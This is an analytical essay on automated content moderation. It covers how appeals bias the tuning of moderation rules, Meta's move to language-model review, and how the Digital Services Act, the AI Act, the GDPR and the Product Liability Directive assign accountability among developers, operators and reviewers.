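A gold set covers only the kinds of posts that someone thought to include. Instagram's nudity classifier once removed a Brazilian picture showing the symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allowed nudity for medical purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that after the Board took up the case, Meta improved the way its software reads text in such images. In 30 days of 2023, the change helped send 2,500 items to human reviewers that the software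 would previously have removed.

Users also know context that their posts don't show. On the Board's advice, Meta let people explain what they had meant when they appealed. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech. Eight in ten of these people used the option, and one in five of those, or roughly 1.1 million, said the post was meant to raise awareness. Some of these claims will be false, but they give an operator far more examples of quoted or condemned abuse than its policy team could write.

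The operator still has to look for patterns in appeals. In another of the Board's cases, a human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of prohibited images, and Meta's software then removed copies of it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. Reviewers corrected the decisions on individual posts, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. An operator could count reversals for each clause and stored case, and suspend either one once reviewers have decided 20 appeals involving it and granted more than half.

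Appeals can reveal errors in the enforcement text only if reviewers judge them by the public rule. If reviewers follow a faulty enforcement text, they will reject the appeals that would expose its errors.

### Who appeals and who doesn't

Many people never appeal because they don't understand the notice, can't find the form or expect to lose. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its first case about a disabled account (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). Many commenters said they had been unable to appeal or had never received an explanation, and others described rejections within moments. These are anecdotes from people with a grievance, but statistics on appeals leave out anyone who could not appeal.

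When a service wrongly leaves a post up, the person who posted it has no reason to appeal, so the mistake won't come to light through an appeal from them. In one Oversight Board case, an account had published two pictures with a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta reviewed them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the account, but criticised it for exposing her to the threats for so long.

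Appeals can also miss a rise in abuse across a whole platform. In January 2025 Meta switched off much of the software that looked for abuse. Threats and hate speech then rose fourfold, according to a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, described in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The group's researchers also pointed to looser rules and more political content, so the software change may explain only part of the rise. Because fewer removals usually lead to fewer appeals, an operator that watched only appeals might have thought moderation was improving.

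If an operator knows how likely each group is to appeal, it can correct for the difference. Assuming that reviewers grant every justified appeal,

$$\text{false removals} \approx \frac{\text{successful appeals}}{\text{share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal}}$$

Suppose a service grants 150 appeals from English speakers and 25 from Tamil speakers in a week. If 30% of wrongly removed English posts lead to an appeal but only 5% of Tamil ones do, each group had 500 posts wrongly removed. A tuner that relies only on granted appeals would treat the English problem as six times as large. To learn the two percentages, people have to label a random sample of removed posts in each language and check which authors appealed.

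### A tuner that learns only from appeals

Viewers' reports tend to push a tuner towards broader rules, while authors' appeals push it towards narrower ones.

Suppose 12,000 posts a week violate a service's harassment policy. The classifier removes 9,000 of them, along with 1,000 permitted posts. Users appeal one in five of the wrongful removals and one in twenty of the correct ones. Reviewers decide all 650 appeals correctly, granting 200 and rejecting 450, and the operator uses those posts as the tuner's entire gold set. The tuner then finds a narrower rule text that prevents three quarters of the wrongful removals but also lets through a tenth of the violations the classifier used to catch.

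| | Appealed posts, current text | Appealed posts, narrower text | Whole service, current text | Whole service, narrower text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 450 of 450 | 405 of 450 | 9,000 of 12,000 | 8,100 of 12,000 |
| False removals | 200 | 50 | 1,000 | 250 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The tuner adopts the narrower text because it raises F1 on the gold set, which is built from appeals. Across the service, F1 falls and 900 more harassing posts stay up each week. The appeals could not have revealed this, because they include only posts that the classifier removed. Recall on the gold set therefore starts at 100%, and the set omits the 3,000 violations that the service was already missing.

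A service might still prefer the narrower text, since it prevents 750 false removals, but people should make that choice after seeing both numbers. Appeals are best used to find new kinds of error, and the weekly random samples described earlier can then show how common each kind is.

The example also shows why a reversal rate is a poor estimate of an error rate. Reviewers granted 31% of the appeals, but only 10% of the removals were wrong.

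### Meta's move to language models

Meta's 2026 changes to enforcement are the largest current test of whether outsiders can find errors in automated moderation. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's experts still write the policies, and the shift does not change its public rules. The figures below therefore don't show that software writes Meta's rules.

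The Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to about 90% or more for some types of content by the end of 2026. World Journal's *Meta加速AI取代人工審查 年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出* attributes both figures to insiders and dates the first to 2026, though one summary of the Financial Times report dates it to 2025. The figures show how much work has moved from people to models, but not how well the models do it.

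In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta said its latest tests showed the new systems making 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and finding 10% more actual violations. If both figures hold on live content, most users are better off. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that published accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) does not discuss the tests.

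An average can also hide worse accuracy for some users. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 on English posts and 200 on posts in other languages. If the models make 600 and 270, they make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more on posts in other languages. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether something like this has happened. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta didn't specify in its statement which model produced the results.

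Employees described a much worse situation to The Guardian in November 2026. They said some moderation teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff and that the software often misread context, especially in languages other than English. Infobae reports that they also found it much harder than before to reach anyone who could reverse a decision. They spoke anonymously and may have seen only the cases that went wrong, so their testimony can't establish an error rate. It is better evidence about staffing and the appeals process, which employees can observe directly.

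Employees also said that even insiders struggle to find out why some decisions happened, because thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the systems rank and classify posts, according to Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). If that is right, an appeal may get a post restored without anyone learning which rule or threshold to fix.

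heise online adds that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Those decisions carry the biases described above, though Meta used other data too. If models take over more of the reviewing, Meta will also have fewer new human decisions to learn from.

### Counting takedowns from outside

Repro Uncensored, a group that documents online censorship, counted 210 cases in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. According to Infobae, all of the 2025 cases were on Meta's platforms, while the 2026 count covers all platforms and includes 514 cases on Meta's. By those figures, the monthly rate on Meta's platforms rose about fivefold. News reports often present both totals as account takedowns on Meta's platforms, which would make the increase about sixfold. The 2025 count includes severe restrictions as well as removals, according to an article reproduced by Repro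 Uncensored.

The count shows that hundreds of people and organisations reported losing accounts or reach, but not that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. According to Arab 48, Meta says that most of the removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules. The group behind the count collects cases through a public reporting form, so the total also rises when more people hear of the form. 7amleh, which monitors the treatment of Palestinian content, similarly says in its *Quarterly Report APRIL* (2026) that a fall in its own count may reflect changes in reporting.

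The details of the cases may be more useful than the total. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, Repro Uncensored could document a reply in only 98, and it doesn't know whether a person wrote any of those replies. To learn from such a list, an operator could recheck every case against its public rules and publish how many decisions it reversed.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a legal right to some of these checks. Suppose a woman in France posts the words a man shouted at her in the street, and a platform removes the post under a clause that bans every slur.

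Article 17 entitles her to a statement of reasons. The platform has to name the restriction and the facts behind it, disclose any use of automated means in the decision, and explain why her post conflicts with the specific term it relies on. The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible and allow her to challenge the decision effectively. Even if her post contains a slur, saying so doesn't explain why a rule against harassment forbids her to report the slur. The article doesn't require the platform to send her the enforcement text or its version number.

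Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge. The original removal can be fully automated, but Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This wording still leaves room for a person to approve a model's recommendation after a glance, which is the kind of oversight Green distrusts. Real review would be expensive but possible. At one minute each, the seven million hate-speech appeals of February 2024 would have occupied about 970 people for six hours a day over twenty working days.

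People who notify a platform of illegal content can also appeal under Article 20 if the platform refuses to act. Their appeals reveal some missed violations that the people who posted them would never report. The appeals may not help with an insult that breaks the platform's rules but no law.

If the woman loses, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The platform must engage in good faith, and if she wins, it pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. The body can't impose a binding solution, but she can still go to court. Its decision covers her post and doesn't change the clause, so the platform should record which clause caused each dispute it loses.

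Article 15 requires the platform to publish a report on its moderation at least once a year, including how many complaints it received and how many decisions it reversed. The report must also give indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of its automated tools. The article does not specify whose judgement counts as correct, so an overseer should ask whether the platform compared its classifier with people applying the public rule or with people applying the enforcement text.

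The Act exempts most small companies from Articles 15, 20 and 21. The complaint and dispute rights also apply only to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. Someone whose private request to an AI model triggers a guardrail will generally have no equivalent right.

### Whether an unpublished edit must be disclosed

Article 14 requires a service's terms to state its restrictions on users' content and describe the policies and tools it uses for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making. The service must also tell users about any significant change to the terms. The Act defines terms as the clauses that govern the contract with users, whatever their name or form. It does not mention enforcement texts or define "significant".

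An operator can reasonably argue that an internal edit doesn't change the terms if it only helps the classifier apply a published rule. For example, the operator probably doesn't need to announce that it has added new slang to the examples under a ban on insults. The argument is much weaker if the edit creates a restriction that users could not have found in the terms. If the public rule allows people to report harassment, deleting the exception for quoted abuse either adds an unpublished restriction or makes the service enforce a rule it does not have. Article 14 also requires services to apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' rights. The better reading is that the operator must disclose the substance of such an edit but not the internal wording, though a court could draw the line elsewhere.

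Changing a threshold can have the same effect without any edit to the rules. After the attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza. The public rules did not show this change. According to the Oversight Board, the software then removed a great deal of permitted content. It removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and rejected the user's appeal, both based on a classifier score and without human review.

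An operator could publish a short, plain notice whenever a rule edit or new threshold reverses more than a set share of decisions, or narrows an exception stated in the public rules. People who want to evade a rule would learn something from these notices, but leaving out exact thresholds and keyword lists would limit how much.

### Official figures on errors and reversals

Meta's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. According to its integrity report, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, and a user whose post has disappeared wants to know what share of removals is wrong. If Meta removed 1% of all content, and wrongly removed 0.1% of all content, one removal in ten would be a mistake. The report also mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a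 very brief part of the quarter.

A change in measurement can also look like a change in content. The estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to new training and procedures for the people who label the samples. Meta now also uses AI to help measure violating content, so its estimates could miss any mistakes that the measuring models share with the models that enforce the rules.

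Overall figures can hide a high error rate in one language. Documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), published in Deeplinks by the digital rights group EFF. That figure is several years old and is weak evidence about the current models, but it shows why reversal statistics need a breakdown by language and by rule. Such a breakdown would have made the 98% success rate of the appeals over the Colombian cartoon hard to miss.

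### What the Oversight Board can add

The Board can study both single posts and whole moderation systems. It accepts that platforms need automation because of their scale, but warns that relying on automation alone suppresses legitimate speech when the software takes little account of context. It wants companies to tell people whether a person or a machine made a decision and to let them explain what a post meant.

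In its decision on the disabled account, the Board adds that an appeal is ineffective if the company reruns the case through the same automated process and expects a different result. The Board would let AI help with appeals, provided the process considers the user's written reasons and prioritizes human review in borderline cases. Article 20(6) is stricter because it prohibits solely automated decisions even in easy cases. An operator can use the Board's principle to test a tuned policy by submitting wrongly removed posts as appeals with explanations and measuring how often the explanations change the result.

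Research by Meta's Oversight Board can find problems that no individual user could notice. Language models refused to generate political criticism more than twice as often when asked about repressive regimes as about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). This finding is about text that models write, so it doesn't show that they remove users' posts in the same way. An operator could check for that by giving its classifier pairs of posts that differ only in the country they criticise.

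The Board's power over rules is limited. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) explains that its decisions on individual content bind Meta, while Meta has to respond to its policy recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. Meta reports that it has committed to implementing, or to exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two kinds of commitment. Under its current charter, the Board also can't hear ordinary appeals from people who have lost their accounts, and its case on the subject came from Meta.

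### Whether a community has to discuss its rules

People can appeal a decision, but by then someone else has usually settled the rule behind it. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that moderation is also a way for a community to govern itself. Volunteer moderators discuss difficult posts, change their minds and revise the guidelines as the community's norms change. Once a model applies the rules, the volunteers gradually lose the experience they need to notice when a rule has stopped working. They may also reword the guidelines to suit the model, until the community has only rules that the software can apply.

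Neumann and colleagues point out that the community doesn't fully control the model either. The community's policy is one instruction among several, and the model developer's instructions normally take priority. They conclude that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. Their short position paper doesn't measure whether communities that adopt these models lose expertise or influence.

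There is also a serious case for automation. Meta (2026) reports that in early tests its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages previously. These are again the company's own results, but a community that insisted on human decisions would have to accept slower action against scams and threats, and more people would have to look at graphic violence. Automation can also give users more say, on a scale no team of moderators could manage by hand. According to the Oversight Board, more than 100 million items in 12 weeks of 2023 triggered a warning that let the author reconsider a post before publishing it.

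Much of this disagreement goes away if people discuss rules and hard cases while software handles routine ones, such as copies of a scam link. People still need to discuss whether members may repeat a slur that someone used against them, because making a classifier more accurate doesn't settle what a community ought to allow.

An operator could give a panel of users twenty posts a month, chosen from successful appeals, random audits and cases where reviewers disagreed. The panel would discuss the posts before seeing the classifier's labels, then publish its reasons. Its decisions could then enter the gold set, so that the tuner adjusts the wording of rules people have already debated. If the panel splits six to four on a post, the gold set should record the split. Otherwise the tuner will treat a narrow majority as certain and may rewrite a clause to match it.

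## Assigning accountability among developers, operators and reviewers

When an appeal or an audit exposes a bad rule, people ask who is responsible. They may mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who has to explain it or who has to pay for it, and the answers often differ. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits someone, the driver caused the crash and deserves the blame, but the employer usually pays. A minister may have to explain to parliament a mistake by an official they have never met. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect that no amount of care would have revealed.

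An automated tuner further separates four kinds of responsibility: causing harm, deserving blame, answering to users and paying compensation. The tuner can cause harm by writing a bad clause, but the other three have to fall to people. An operator that treats all four as one is likely to blame whoever was closest to the cause, or may conclude that nobody owes users an explanation because nobody was careless.

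### Many hands

Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejects putting all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have known little, or spreading it over the whole organisation, which would excuse every individual. He would ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

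In *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, Helen Nissenbaum (1996) argues that responsibility for software is hard to assign because many people contribute to it. A program may contain parts that strangers wrote years earlier for another purpose. People also treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, while software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. These problems also occur in content moderation, where one company trains the classifier, another writes the policy and a third may host the model.

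Under Thompson's approach, several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. Robert Nozick made the general point in 1974, when he wrote that responsibility is not a bucket that holds less after each person takes a share. Compensation is different because the companies have to divide a fixed sum owed to the victim. An inquiry that looks for percentages of blame is probably confusing blame with compensation.

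### The responsibility gap and its critics

Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it would be unjust to hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does if it keeps learning in use. To be responsible, he argues, a person must know the relevant facts and have enough control to choose a different outcome. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, but a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

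An automated tuner fits his description well. Nobody at the operator decides to change "insult" to "comment negatively", and nobody could have predicted that edit the week before.

The argument for a responsibility gap is weakest where it assumes how much a person has to predict. An operator doesn't need to foresee the exact clause to be responsible, just as a dog owner doesn't need to know which child the dog will bite. It is enough that the operator could have known that F1 takes no account of who bears the false removals. The condition of tracing, described earlier, relies on the same idea. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2015) argues that whether a gap appears depends on people's choices about how to build and govern a technology, however complex it is. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) goes further, arguing that people's practices of holding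 one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new kinds of machine.

Matthias still has a point about blame. If an operator carefully tests an edit in every group it can identify, and the edit harms people in a way that no one in the field had seen before, it is hard to name anyone who deserves blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates culpability from the duty to explain what happened and the duty to prevent future harm. Those duties remain even when no one is culpable, and the operator can still explain the harm, compensate people and change its tests.

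### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because it showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. Investigators and newspapers put much of the blame on operator error. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. The pilots made serious mistakes, so the idea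 of a crumple zone doesn't require the human to be blameless. Elish objects that focusing on those mistakes hides the role of the people who designed the panel, the training and the handover.

Her evidence is a few detailed histories, which can't show how often blame is misplaced. But the risk is easy to see in rule review. The approval log lists the reviewer's name beside the bad clause, while the name of the person who chose the score may be in the minutes of a meeting two years earlier, or may not have been recorded at all. A rising F1 on the approval screen is also like the light at Three Mile Island, because it is accurate but doesn't measure what the reviewer needs to know.

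### Control, knowledge and benefit

A common principle is that responsibility should follow control, knowledge and benefit. It sounds fair, but each part needs some adjustment.

Responsibility has to follow both the control people have and the control they gave up but could have kept. Otherwise, an operator could escape responsibility by handing every decision to the automated tuner. Control that exists only on paper must not count, such as a veto that can only block forty edits together with an urgent fix.

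If people were accountable only for what they actually knew, an operator could avoid blame by never measuring how often posts in each dialect are wrongly removed. People should therefore also be accountable for what they could reasonably have found out, which depends on their position. A platform with a research department can find out much more than a volunteer who runs a forum.

Unlike the other factors, benefit doesn't determine who is at fault. A charity that gives away a classifier may gain nothing from it, but that doesn't excuse staying silent about a dangerous flaw it knows of. A platform that profits from a rule change isn't careless if it had no way to foresee the harm. Benefit is still a good reason to make someone pay, because a company that keeps the savings from automation shouldn't leave its users with the losses.

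Control and knowledge are better guides to who is to blame, while benefit is more relevant to who should pay. The operator should assign the duty to explain to a specific role in advance, so that users don't have to wait for an inquiry before anyone talks to them.

### One clause, one update and 23,000 removals

Suppose an operator rents a classifier from an outside developer to apply a written content policy. Each week, speakers of one dialect write 50,000 posts that the policy permits, and the classifier removes 1,000 of them. Friends who speak the dialect often greet each other with words that outsiders take as insults. The operator's head of policy has set the tuner to maximise F1, with no limit on wrongful removals for any dialect group.

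The tuner changes "Do not insult other users" to "Do not use insulting language towards other users". A reviewer approves this edit and thirty-nine others in a two-hour session. Two weeks later, the developer updates the model, and the new version applies broad clauses more readily. Four weeks after that, an audit finds the problem and the operator restores the old clause.

An investigator could rerun the same posts under all four combinations of text and model.

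| False removals a week in the dialect group | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Old clause | 1,000 (2%) | 1,500 (3%) |
| Broader clause | 2,500 (5%) | 6,000 (12%) |

With both the clause and the update in place, the service wrongly removes 5,000 more posts a week than before. Reversing the clause alone would prevent 4,500 of these removals, and reversing the update alone would prevent 3,500. These figures add up to 8,000, which is more than the total increase, so they can't be used as shares of the harm.

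One way to divide the combined effect is to average each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes could have arrived. The clause adds 1,500 if it comes first and 4,500 if it comes second, for an average of 3,000. The update adds 500 if it comes first and 3,500 if it comes second, for an average of 2,000. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. The two companies could use them to split a bill, but the averages don't measure blame, because they would be the same whether the developer had warned the operator about the problem or hidden it.

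The extra removals total 23,000 over the six weeks, and 20,000 of them came after the update. Blame for the extra removals depends on what people could have done at each step.

1. Setting the goal. The head of policy had the authority to set a limit for each group, and researchers had published evidence of dialect bias in classifiers by 2019. On these facts, the head of policy deserves more blame than anyone else.
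2. Writing the clause. The tuner is a cause and nothing more. The engineers who run it should have attached the flipped decisions to the proposal, sorted by group where they could identify one.
3. Approving the edit. The reviewer had three minutes, the new wording and two F1 scores, so she isn't to blame for missing the effect on dialect speakers. She could have told her managers that nobody can review forty edits in two hours. If she did and they ignored her, the failure is theirs.
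4. Updating the model. The developer should have tested the new version on broad and narrow policies and told its customers what changed. The operator should have repeated its own tests before relying on the new version.
5. Watching the results. A weekly check by dialect would have shown the rate rising from 2% to 5% before the update arrived. Restoring the old clause after that first week would have prevented about 19,500 of the 23,000 removals.

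The operator should explain each removal to the user affected, since it removed the post and the user may never have heard of the developer. For the same reason, the operator should pay any compensation first, then recover part of it from the developer if the contract between the two companies allows.

### Which records would settle it

Several of those judgements depend on facts that an investigator would have to establish. An approval log would show that the reviewer gave approval, but not whether they had examined what they approved.

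| Question | Record that would answer it | How the answer moves the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone know about the dialect gap? | Dated test results by group, and who received them | Towards whoever knew and could have acted |
| What could the reviewer see? | A copy of the approval screen, with the time spent and the length of the queue | Away from her if the screen left out the flipped decisions |
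| Could she refuse? | Earlier refusals and what happened after them | Away from her if managers overrode them or released the edits anyway |
| Did the developer warn its customers? | Release notes, internal test results and delivery dates | Towards the operator if it ignored a clear warning |
| Who switched on the new model? | The configuration log and the contract's terms on updates | Towards the developer if the operator couldn't delay the update |
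| Would either change have been safe alone? | Saved copies of both texts, both models and the posts | Towards whoever combined them without testing |

The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from source data to final effect that records each handoff between software agents. The idea is just as useful for handoffs between people and companies. When moderation rules are tuned automatically, the tuner passes a proposal to the reviewer, the reviewer passes an approval to the release software, and the developer passes a model to the operator. The record of each handoff should include what the recipient was told, which ordinary version records usually omit.

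The requirement in the last row of the table is often the hardest to meet. A developer that hosts a closed model may retire the old version within months, and then no one can rerun the comparison. An operator can ask for its contract to include continued access to the old version, or at least enough notice to run both versions on the same posts.

### The AI Act and ordinary moderation

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Developers are therefore usually providers and operators are usually deployers, but an operator that builds its own classifier is both a provider and a deployer.

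The Act's human oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* requires the provider to build such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard the system's output and stop the system. *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them, and must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain risks.

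The policy manager who has two hours to review forty edits would be a poor example of compliance. She has the training, but it would be hard to argue that she has enough authority or support. Article 26 doesn't mention time, so an operator that borrows its wording should add a requirement for enough time.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

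Even after 2027, ordinary moderation classifiers will probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice, but doesn't list content moderation as a use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. They also exclude general recommender systems that may influence political opinions but aren't intended to influence an election. The same reasoning should exclude a classifier that removes political posts for breaking general rules, though this is an inference from a consultation draft, and the final guidelines or a court could differ.

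A classifier's purpose can affect whether it counts as high-risk. An employer that screens staff messages to evaluate workers' behaviour may be using a high-risk system, although the same model would not be high-risk on a public forum. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't take the employer's system out of the category. The draft guidelines also treat linked components that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a provider couldn't avoid the classification by describing the tuner and the classifier as separate products. Software that helps an outside body settle disputes under the Digital Services Act seems to fall outside the category, because the draft excludes dispute procedures with non-binding results.

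### Parts of the Act that already matter

Some provisions of the amended Act already apply to moderation. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. An operator that doesn't train rule reviewers in how a classifier responds to edits would have trouble showing that it had met even this duty.

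The July 2026 amendments also help with the dialect problem. Labels that reveal someone's ethnic origin are sensitive personal data, which European law normally restricts. The new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must control access to the sensitive data and delete it when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An operator can therefore no longer say that the law always prevents it from checking for bias, but the Article doesn't require it to check.

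A stricter rule applies to image generators. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned supplying a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The amending regulation lists prompt guardrails and content classifiers as possible safeguards. Suppose a tuner narrows a guardrail's clause on undressing people in photographs because it blocks too many swimwear adverts. If the edit makes such images easy to produce again, the provider may be in breach of the ban, regardless of who or what wrote the new wording. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500. A person should have to approve every edit to that clause.

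### GDPR, SCHUFA and decisions about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers individual decisions whether or not the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

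Removing one joke will rarely affect a user significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but banning a shopkeeper's account could. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X's automated restriction of Danny Mekić's account, partly because he used the account for work.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the Article's scope in the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the lender often couldn't explain the score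 and the agency wouldn't have to.

Many developers of hosted classifiers are in a similar position to SCHUFA. If a developer's model scores accounts for fraud risk and the platform bans nearly everyone above a threshold, the developer may be making the decision in the legal sense. No court appears to have settled this for moderation. The comparison is weaker when the classifier applies a policy written by the operator, because SCHUFA designed its own scoring method. The argument is therefore stronger when the developer also supplies the policy or the threshold.

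Approving a rule is unlikely to count as human involvement in the decisions that follow from it. European data protection authorities have long advised that the person must be able to change the particular decision and must consider the relevant data. For example, someone who approved a rule in March has not seen any data about a shopkeeper whose account the classifier bans under that rule in May.

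### The UK test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

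UK organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. An operator that provides these safeguards can admit that a machine made the decision, so it has less reason to pretend that a person did. But the UK's data protection regulator reported in March 2026, after contact with more than 30 employers, that most did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions.

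The test's wording is useful to overseers, but it sets no numerical threshold. A moderator who confirms 500 bans in an hour spends about seven seconds on each, which is hard to call meaningful. A moderator who spends ten minutes on a ban but can't overrule the classifier fails the test for lack of authority.

### Who pays when software changes after sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness. It expressly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

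Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new Directive removes this defence for defects that come from updates, missing safety updates or related services, if these were within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. If a defendant refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, which gives companies another reason to keep records.

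Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for it, so an operator that rewrites the enforcement text may become liable in this way. Where no other safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee and also increases the danger. A routine edit probably won't qualify, because the developer of a classifier that reads a written policy expects customers to edit that policy. An operator might meet the threshold by turning a spam filter into the only safeguard on a chatbot for suicidal teenagers.

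The 23,000 removals wouldn't lead to compensation under this Directive. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination and pure economic loss don't create liability by themselves. A dialect speaker who lost posts would have to rely on contract law, data protection law or other national rules. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI in 2025.

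The Directive is much more likely to matter for guardrails. If an automated tuner loosens a rule on self-harm and a chatbot then gives a user instructions that lead to an injury, the victim could have a claim against the chatbot's manufacturer. The fact that software wrote the edit would do little to help the manufacturer's defence.

### When the operator writes the policy for someone else's open model

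Suppose a hobby forum downloads an open classifier, writes its own harassment policy and sets up a tuner to revise it. The developer can't see the forum's posts, recall the downloaded copies or make the forum install a fix, so the forum has nearly all the control. If the earlier case had involved this arrangement, the developer's update would have had no effect until the forum chose to install it, and the forum would have been to blame for installing it untested.

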